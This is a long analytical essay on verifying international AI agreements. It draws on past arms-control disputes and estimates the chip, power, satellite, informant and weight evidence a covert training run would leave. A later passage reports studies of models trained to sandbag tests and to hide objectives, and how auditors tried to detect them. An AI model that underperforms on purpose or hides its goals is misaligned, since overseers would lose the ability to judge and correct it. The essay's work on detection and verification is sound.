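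Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the decision to speak out, arguing that the evidence might not have been enough to "convict" but that waiting for certainty would have risked thousands of lives. That is a good argument for asking questions in public and demanding access, but Haig presented a hypothesis as a finding. Tucker suggests requiring the balance of probabilities for voicing concern or requesting an inspection, and something close to the criminal standard for sanctions. The first standard seems too high, since an inspection is often the only way to learn whether a suspicion is probably correct. He is more persuasive when he argues that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of a sound method, not from careless work.

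The United States repeated the mistake in August 1998, when it destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. The published evidence was a single soil sample that contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. No neutral laboratory had confirmed the result, and nobody had taken control samples or verified the chain of custody. Yet a government might well have called this sample "credible evidence", which is the test for using force in the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues.

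### Iraq and the missing receipts

Iraq's case was unusual because the Security Council had required the accused state to produce the evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under international supervision. Iraq hid part of what it had, including its entire biological weapons programme, which it admitted to only in 1995. It also secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991 without keeping proper records. Inspectors left in 1998.

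Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had thirty days to submit a complete account of its programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further material breach. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, but much of the material was old and left the main gaps unexplained. For instance, Iraq said it had destroyed all its anthrax in 1991 but could not prove it.

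The United States also claimed to have positive evidence. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and analysts disagreed only about what they were for. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes matched the dimensions and alloy of those in an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented. The classified intelligence estimate of October 2002 recorded these objections, but senior officials spoke in public as if the question were nearly settled.

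The evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. The German intelligence service questioned him and passed reports to the Americans but did not let them interview him. Some German and American officials doubted him. Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless presented the laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 as fact, supported by four sources. American military intelligence had already labelled one of the other three sources a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people who prepared the speech. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

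He said that trucks drove in and out of a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall blocking their path. American analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. UN inspectors visited the site days after Powell's speech, found the wall solid and took samples, which contained no trace of biological weapons.

The inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. In less than four months, the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, and they usually got in without difficulty. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew somewhat beyond its legal limit of 150 kilometres, and they had destroyed about 70 of those missiles by the time the war began. Hans Blix, who now led these inspections, later said that tips from intelligence services had led to finds at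 only three sites, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme or that the tubes were for anything other than rockets.

Blix told the Council the same day that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country and questioned officials who no longer had a government to protect. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme in the mid-1990s. It found only scattered old munitions. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

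### Failing to prove innocence

In February 2003 Blix told the Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing from Iraq's accounts, but warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". American and British leaders repeatedly made this central mistake, listing quantities that Iraq could not account for and speaking of them as stockpiles.

A missing receipt is weak evidence when an innocent state would probably be missing it too. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that Iraq kept its weapons or destroyed them. If it kept them, it certainly cannot document their destruction. If it destroyed them in secret in 1991, there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that it still cannot. Iraq's failure to produce the documents should then raise the estimate that it has weapons from 50 to only 56 per cent:

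0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

The anthrax case fits this calculation. The Survey Group learned that Iraqi staff had poured some of the anthrax onto the ground near one of Saddam's palaces and had never told the inspectors because they feared his reaction. Saddam also wanted Iran to think that he might still have weapons. An innocent government can therefore have reasons to behave like a guilty one, and an analyst who ignores those reasons will read too much into its behaviour.

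Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, went further, arguing in January 2003 that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. But if finding weapons would have supported the accusation that Iraq had them, finding none had to weaken it, at least slightly. Anyone who treats both results as confirmation is no longer testing the accusation. The explanation of the wall as a deception had the same flaw.

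The Security Council could reasonably demand an account in Resolution 1441, because Iraq controlled the evidence, had lied for years and had broken its duty to destroy its weapons under supervision. The inspectors could fairly find that Iraq had not accounted for the weapons. That finding justified further inspections and continued import limits, but it did not establish that the weapons still existed. An AI agreement that treats withheld logs as a violation would similarly tempt parties to treat missing records as proof of a covert training run. If a state could not account for 5,000 chips that it claimed to have scrapped, the other parties could reasonably demand access and stop further deliveries, but they could not conclude that the chips were training a model. Requiring witnesses whenever a state scraps chips would avoid much of the problem.

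The error led to years of war in Iraq, in which almost 4,500 American soldiers and, by most counts, well over 100,000 civilians died. The error also made later, better-founded accusations harder to act on. When the British House of Commons voted against military action after the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, many members brought up Iraq.

### Two legal tests of one missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not ban missiles for ships and aircraft, and a party could test those over longer distances from land if the launcher was fixed and used only for tests.

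Russia appears to have used this exception as cover. Daniel Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, described the method in a November 2018 briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Russia first flew the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. An observer who saw only one kind of test might have thought the testing was legal, but together the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

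The accusation therefore depended on showing that the same missile had flown in both kinds of test, which is hard to do without revealing how the tests were monitored. A developer could split a training run in a similar way, by training a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP at one site, then copying the weights to another and continuing with the same amount there. Someone who knows only the chip-hours would see what look like two permitted runs, each under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, though the model has received 1.6 × 10²⁴ in total.

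The United States was slow to disclose its case that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty. According to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States had noticed worrying activity by 2008 and began to inform members of Congress in late 2011. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made the charge public in July 2014, without naming the missile or citing any evidence. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, a White House official, named it in a speech in November 2017. By then Russia had finished flight-testing the missile and, according to press reports, had deployed it.

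Russia denied everything and asked for more information. Outsiders could sympathise, since a charge about an unnamed missile is hard to rebut. In private, however, the United States had given Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Coats said that Russia kept asking in order to learn how the Americans had found out. That may well be true, but an innocent state could sensibly have asked the same thing. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after Washington published its name, and then claimed that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. Naming the missile in 2014 would probably have exposed the first denial three years earlier, though outsiders can't judge what that would have revealed about American sources.

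In January 2019 Russia offered to show the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. NATO countries stayed away, reasonably, because seeing a canister does not show how far a missile can fly. A proper examination might have been more useful. According to the Congressional Research Service, a cruise missile's range under the treaty is the distance it covers until its fuel runs out, and estimates of its fuel and weight help to calculate this. Measuring the fuel tank would therefore have helped experts estimate the range, if they could be sure that Russia was showing them the real missile.

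No inspector had a right to do that, because the treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides finished destroying their missiles. The ban itself had no end date, but the negotiators had designed the inspections to check that the old missiles were gone. Inspectors could visit only sites designated in the treaty, so even an extension might not have led them to a new missile. The treaty's commission for resolving disputes met in 2016 and 2017, but it consisted only of the parties and had no neutral members to break the deadlock. Drafters of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they let inspections lapse once every chip on the original register has been counted or scrapped.

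The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the American withdrawal took effect. President Trump had cited Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. On 22 August the State Department released a report with further background on the charge against Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*.

Stronger public evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and a military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reported that this missile killed four people in the Lviv region and that analysts examined images of debris marked "9M729". The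 Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Ukraine's prosecutors later gave the distance in writing.

A flight of more than twice the treaty's limit fits the American account far better than the Russian one, although Ukraine has an obvious interest in this story and Russia could have improved the missile after the treaty ended. The United States lost several years in which it might have rallied its allies with a stronger public case. Earlier disclosure might not have saved the treaty, since Russia seems to have wanted the missile more than the ban.

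### What separated the true charges from the false ones

| Accusation | Independence of sources | Physical samples | American disclosure | Access to the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Weak at first; later strong, with doctors, families and weather records | None at first; autopsy specimens years later | Limited | The city from 1992; not the laboratory |
| Yellow rain | Weak, with most Laotian accounts from two camps | Leaves, blood and tissue, with poor controls and custody | Published reports, but secret intelligence withheld | Refused |
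| Iraq | Weaker than it looked, especially on the mobile laboratories | Aluminium tubes | Selective, with doubts played down | Wide, for almost four months |
| 9M729 | Impossible for outsiders to judge | None in public until debris in Ukraine | Late and partial | None |

For telling true accusations from false ones, asking how often an object turns up for innocent reasons mattered more than having the object. The United States had leaves from Cambodia and aluminium tubes from Iraq, and misread both. It showed the public no part of the Russian missile, but its accusation was apparently right. The government's yellow rain investigators hardly asked about innocent explanations. The Energy Department's experts did ask about the tubes, but senior officials overruled them.

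Access helped most where the alleged activity leaves lasting traces and the accuser was willing to change its mind. Scientists solved the Sverdlovsk case once they could talk to people in the city. Inspectors in Iraq had better access than investigators in the other three cases, and their results pointed toward the correct conclusion, but the US government had largely made up its mind.

Withholding intelligence about the 9M729 made it easy for a probable violator to deny the accusation for years. In the Iraq case, secrecy kept outside specialists from seeing how much of the accusation depended on one defector's story. Meselson could rebut the yellow rain accusation only because officials had explained their theory of the pollen in public briefings. An accuser may still have to protect a source, but some of the information it withholds would endanger nobody if published. For example, a government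 that claims to have detected a training run from a foreign data centre's power readings can publish how often its method wrongly flags data centres that are only running finished models.

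## The evidence a covert training run would leave

No such error rate is public for power readings, or for most of the other traces a covert training run might leave. Nobody has publicly caught a state hiding such a run, so analysts have no confirmed cases to test their methods on. They can still calculate what a run of a given size needs, then ask how much of that an outsider could notice and when.

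### Chips, time and power

An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of the maximum, or 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Suppose also that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. This is close to the figure for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the site as having 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

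To finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, in 30 days (2.59 million seconds), a developer would need

10²⁴ / (3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 1,000 chips

and about 1.4 megawatts. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Size of run | Duration | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit for post-training | 30 days | 100 | 0.14 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for training | 30 days | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
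| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 16 | 0.02 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the largest runs of 2025 | 90 days | 160,000 | 230 MW |

The draft leaves at most 16 chips unregistered. Scher and colleagues estimate that these chips would need two years, not five, which implies that they work about 2.5 times as fast as the five-year figure assumes. A developer might approach that speed by using 8-bit numbers.

The energy a training run uses depends very little on how many chips share the work. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about one gigawatt-hour, roughly what ninety American households use in a year. Many factories use far more, so the run could easily go unnoticed in a region's electricity statistics.

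The largest run in the table would need about 490 gigawatt-hours and a building that is easy to spot, but lawful companies own such buildings too. *Google Omaha* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes a site in Nebraska with the capacity of about 199,000 H100s, which uses 237 megawatts for its computers alone. Analysts would have a strong case for an inspection if they found an identical site that was not on any list of declared data centres, but they could learn almost nothing about training from the same pictures if the host had declared it.

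### Missing chips

The earliest evidence of a large run would probably be in the records of the companies that make and sell chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a registered building. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that this tracking would still work if governments lowered the compute threshold, while searches for hidden data centres would be the first method to fail.

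Chips already sold are harder to track. According to the same survey, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. More work would probably trace many of these, according to the survey, and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for six of the largest runs in the table at once.

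Chips can go missing without being hidden, because owners scrap them, resell them, leave them in warehouses or make mistakes in their paperwork. A good register could still reveal that 160,000 chips had disappeared, since that is 0.8 per cent of the world's stock. To reveal that 1,000 had disappeared, it would have to be accurate to about one chip in 20,000.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check on each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours if they were all gathered in one place.

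A comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a second estimate, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation" if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments were competent. The group gives this range 80 per cent confidence. That is 20,000 to 280,000 of today's chips, though the scenario assumes the world will have many more chips by the time of the deal.

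Both estimates are untested judgments by forecasters, and the second concerns only unambiguous evidence. A diversion that leaves none may still leave plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as a shipment that never reached its buyer. If an agreement required unambiguous evidence for an inspection, the missing shipment could not justify one.

Customs and bank records could help explain where missing chips went. Wasil, Reed and colleagues write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a surge of chip imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need would indicate non-compliance. That seems too strong, because a company that expects tighter export controls has good reason to buy early. But the surge would justify asking where the chips are. The State Department already makes similar checks on American arms exports, before and after shipment, through its Blue Lantern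 programme.

A thousand H100s would cost about $30 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen, and many ordinary companies spend that much on equipment. The 160,000 chips for the largest run would cost about $5 billion. Banks would notice a purchase of that size, but they would also see similar payments from every large cloud company. A developer could rent chips instead, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests searching financial data for rentals as well.

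### Buildings and heat

A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, so satellites can give warning long before training begins. The Federation of American Scientists followed a project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer had said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Images from that August showed part of the main building's foundations still exposed. Analysts can use images from this stage to estimate how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

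Satellites show much less once the roof is on. The Federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to following a site's operations or finding an unknown data centre from scratch. *How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about finding one, citing a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

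This seems to be the only measured detection rate for any of the signals, and it comes from a small sample. A program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The detection rate also does not show how many warehouses and factories an inspectorate would wrongly flag when searching a whole country. Presumably, nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state deliberately conceals its chips, nobody can fully rule out a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000.

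Cooling equipment is the best clue in such images. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is unusual enough to ask about. Cooling equipment stops being a useful clue as clusters get smaller. A thousand chips need the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and a hundred fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

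Analysts can also estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units. For Colossus, Epoch AI's method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the expected 300 but is far too wide to show that a run slightly exceeded a limit. Overhead images are much better for enforcing rules about things that can be counted outdoors. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI's permits covered 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

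Thermal cameras can show whether a building is in use. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt data centre unit that was due to start in October 2025. The cooling equipment was in place but uniformly cold, so the unit was not yet running. Similar pictures could help clear a suspected state, because a model cannot be training in a cold building. A warm building might be in use for training a model, answering customers' questions or mining bitcoin. A government can also refuse to let foreign drones fly over its territory, so an accuser may have to rely on satellites.

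### Electricity and network traffic

Electricity meters can show that a site is busy during a run, and old bills can show it afterwards. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, while a training run uses roughly the same amount around the clock. So do cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

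There are enough lawful data centres alone to make a covert site hard to pick out. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low because it omits many company and Chinese sites. An inspectorate could visit a few hundred large buildings, but not every building that uses as much power as a hundred AI chips, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much.

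Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's FLOP from its energy use, but they warn that the estimate may be too coarse to detect small violations. If the chips reach 30 per cent of their maximum speed, for example, one gigawatt-hour is enough for about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft allows with approval. If they reach 50 per cent, it is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴, which the draft forbids. Analysts could not tell which had happened without knowing how efficient the developer was.

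Nobody seems to have published a detection rate for power monitoring. An accuser would also need help from the local electricity company or a spy inside it.

Network traffic is even less informative from outside. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, but this traffic stays inside the building. Outsiders might see only the occasional download of a dataset or upload of a saved model. A site with high power use and little internet traffic is probably not running a popular chatbot, but it could be forecasting the weather or designing drugs. *How to Catch a GPU* does not estimate how often such monitoring would succeed.

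### People who know

Before a large project begins, specialists may change jobs, move to an unfamiliar town or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that his American colleagues had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right. But the same inference would be much weaker in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, and engineers who disappear from view may have joined a start-up.

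Someone who has been inside the building is a much better source. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves cooling technicians, hardware suppliers and operators as well as AI researchers. They can come forward before, during or long after a run, but what they can establish depends on their job. A technician can report a hall full of unregistered chips, which already violates the draft. To show that the chips trained a model, an accuser would need someone who worked on the run or saw its records.

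The chance that somebody reports a covert training run rises quickly with the number of people who know about it. If each of 20 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent. With 300 people it is 95 per cent. But if fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the chance of a report from 300 people is only 3 per cent. Nobody knows which individual chance is more realistic for a secret government project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

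Paying and protecting informants could make reports more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million. People who invent stories normally earn nothing, because their reports don't lead to a penalty. An AI agreement would also need to pay only for reports that lead to penalties, because invented reports can do harm, as Curveball's did in Iraq.

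A determined government could stop its citizens from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, so that employees don't have to initiate contact. However, an engineer may give evasive answers out of fear rather than guilt.

Even an honest informant can be wrong. A technician may see thousands of chips and assume they are training a model when they are only running one. A tip should therefore be enough to start an inspection if it contains details that inspectors can check, such as a building, a delivery date or a serial number.

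### Logs from monitored clusters

At a declared site, the main evidence is a record of what each chip did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator lists its jobs and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. By the figures above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which is roughly 10 per cent of a month's capacity at a site with 10,000 chips, or 4 per cent at the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume. At a site with 160,000 chips it is 0.6 per cent, so larger sites need more accurate records.

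An operator's declared jobs can account for all of its computing and still be falsely described, so inspectors would re-run some of the jobs and compare the results. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 jobs of equal size and lies about ten. Inspectors who re-run a random 5 per cent have a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten, and the chance rises to 89 per cent if they re-run 20 per cent. Re-running jobs without leaking the operator's code would require a data centre that both sides trust, and none exists.

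*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another kind of record. Devices on the cables between a cluster and the outside world would compute a hash of all the data that passed. (A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data.) An auditor could later demand the original data, check that it produced the same hash, and have a secure facility examine it. The record would be made during training but remain useful for years. Inspectors would hold only the hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the contents, so the method comes close to Daley's idea of filterability.

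A gap in the logs is weak evidence of a forbidden run, because it has many innocent causes, including crashed jobs, failed disks and badly written software.

### Which signals matter at which size

| Cluster | Useful from outside | Little use from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 chips, 230 MW | Construction, cooling, power supply, chip purchases, informants | Network traffic |
| 10,000 chips, 14 MW | Cooling towers, chip records, informants, sometimes power data | Network traffic |
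| 1,000 chips, 1.4 MW | Chip records, informants, financial data | Satellite images, power data |
| 16 to 100 chips | Informants, sometimes chip records | Every physical signal |

If a ban applied only above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, satellites could find most undeclared sites able to exceed that limit within a few months. The parties could not rely on satellites to enforce the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site able to exceed it may look like a supermarket. They would depend on the chip register and on people willing to talk. These sources usually produce a discrepancy or a tip, so requiring strong evidence before an inspection would make the lower limit almost unenforceable at undeclared sites.

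The smaller clusters in the table are also the least studied. Epoch AI told 404 Media, for its article *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power, and that larger sites are more likely to be reported. It also warned that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because companies sometimes keep rental agreements secret.

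### Training spread over many small sites

A developer can in principle split one training run among many separate groups of chips. The draft already counted chips as a single cluster if they worked together over a network, but inspectors who found one small group might not be able to show that it was part of a larger cluster. In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a change to address this problem.

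The original definition covered any cluster with more computing speed than sixteen H100s. The new one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount that sixteen H100s have. Slow chips with plenty of memory can be useful for training, and larger groups of them could go unregistered under the old definition. The change also helps an accuser, because inspectors can look up a chip's memory capacity in its specifications without knowing what the chip was doing.

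MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and would require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might report the operation. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments. The argument is persuasive for a frontier-scale model but weaker for a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need far fewer chips and therefore far fewer people.

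### Several layers of checks

Every signal either has a possible innocent explanation or fails to reveal training runs below a certain size, so most recent proposals combine several signals. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own once fully developed.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record traces of what each chip computes | Some versions are common, but not secure against a determined state |
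| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared jobs account for all the computing | Needs research and a trusted place to re-run jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give insiders a safe way to report | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Could start now |
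| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the host's help | Already exists |

They treat satellite images as a supplement to these layers and consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips is therefore slightly too small for their scheme as designed.

If three layers each miss 30 per cent of violations and fail independently, all three miss the same violation less than 3 per cent of the time. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared weakness, such as a compromised inspectorate, disables all three at once, the chance of a miss rises to about 12 per cent. Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites in a year, three independent layers will flag 14 per cent of them at least once. Inspectors should therefore check an alarm from one layer against the others before anyone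 makes an accusation.

The technical layers will take longer to put in place than the human ones, and estimates of how long vary. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in under two years, although most of the methods they survey need years of research. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise that plan, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

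The shorter estimates seem optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a hostile government, since nobody has yet tested it against one. By contrast, MIRI notes that inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. But they could not yet reliably tell from power and network readings whether those chips were training a model or running one.

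## What model weights can and cannot prove

A finished model holds almost no trace of how its developer made it, so inspectors who cannot tell from outside whether chips are training a model are unlikely to find out from a copy of the model, whether it comes from an informant, a seized drive or the host. Weights are only numbers, and very different training runs can produce files that look alike. Uranium particles, by contrast, stayed at Iranian sites for 16 years and showed that someone had processed the metal.

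### Two files of the same size

Anyone who opens a model file can read the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected) and count its parameters, or weights. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of them for each token. Someone with the file could confirm both facts.

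A weights file does not show how many tokens the developer trained the model on, or when, where or why it did so. Without the token count, inspectors cannot estimate the training compute with the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

Suppose inspectors obtain a model with 70 billion parameters. If its developer used 1.4 trillion tokens, the run took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

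At two bytes a parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, whether the developer trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. The shorter run would take about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the longer one 6.3 × 10²⁴. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the shorter run would be legal with approval, while the longer one would use about six times the limit. Both are realistic, since DeepMind trained Chinchilla on roughly 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022 and Meta trained a Llama 3 model of the same size on roughly 15 trillion in 2024.

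A checkpoint saved during training would be more useful than the finished weights. Developers save checkpoints to resume training after a crash, and a full one usually includes running averages for every weight and the number of training steps completed. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it takes up about a terabyte. Inspectors who found one would have good evidence that somebody had been training the model, and could estimate the number of training tokens from the step count. But nobody needs this extra data to use the finished model, and a developer can delete it or change the step count in seconds.

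Inspectors can sometimes use a model's answers to work out the earliest date its training could have ended. A model that correctly describes an election held in March must have received some training after the election. Inspectors cannot work out the latest date this way, because a developer can train a model in December on text that stops in January.

### Estimating compute from ability

A model trained on more tokens usually predicts text better, so inspectors could try to work backwards from its performance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

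prediction error = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

For 70 billion parameters, this formula gives an error of 1.94 after 1.4 trillion tokens and 1.86 after 15 trillion, though other researchers have disputed the exact constants. More than ten times the compute lowers the error by only about 4 per cent. Cleaner data or a better training method could easily do the same, so inspectors who relied on the error alone might suspect a skilled developer who obeyed the limit or clear an inefficient one who broke it.

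A state could also hand over a model that performs below its ability on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined whether such models can be detected. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests based only on the models' answers failed because the underperforming models closely imitated weaker ones. Further training on as little as one correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, which caused false alarms.

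Inspectors who have the weights can do this extra training themselves, even if the host objects. They would still need to know that they have the right file, which Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties of testing another country's models. Security features in Nvidia chips could confirm that the weights under test are the ones in everyday use, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a government. A weak test result therefore does little to show whether a state complied, but an unexpectedly strong one is a good reason to ask how the developer achieved it.

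### Searching the weights for objectives and data

Interpretability research tries to determine what a model's internal calculations represent. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This is encouraging for determining whether a captured model is dangerous, although a hostile state would not supply the training data. Interpretability would not help verify compliance with a limit on training FLOP, because even a complete account of what a model computes would not show how long the training took.

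Other tests are meant to detect whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that existing methods barely beat random guessing on large language models in most settings.

A more promising approach pools many weak signals. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes an earlier method that compares a model's performance on a whole training set with its performance on similar texts held back from training. An inspector would first need the right collection of texts, which a government hiding a run would be unlikely to provide. Such a test could support a charge that a developer used forbidden data, such as stolen virology files, but would not show whether the rest of the training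 used one trillion tokens or fifteen trillion.

### Tracing one model to another

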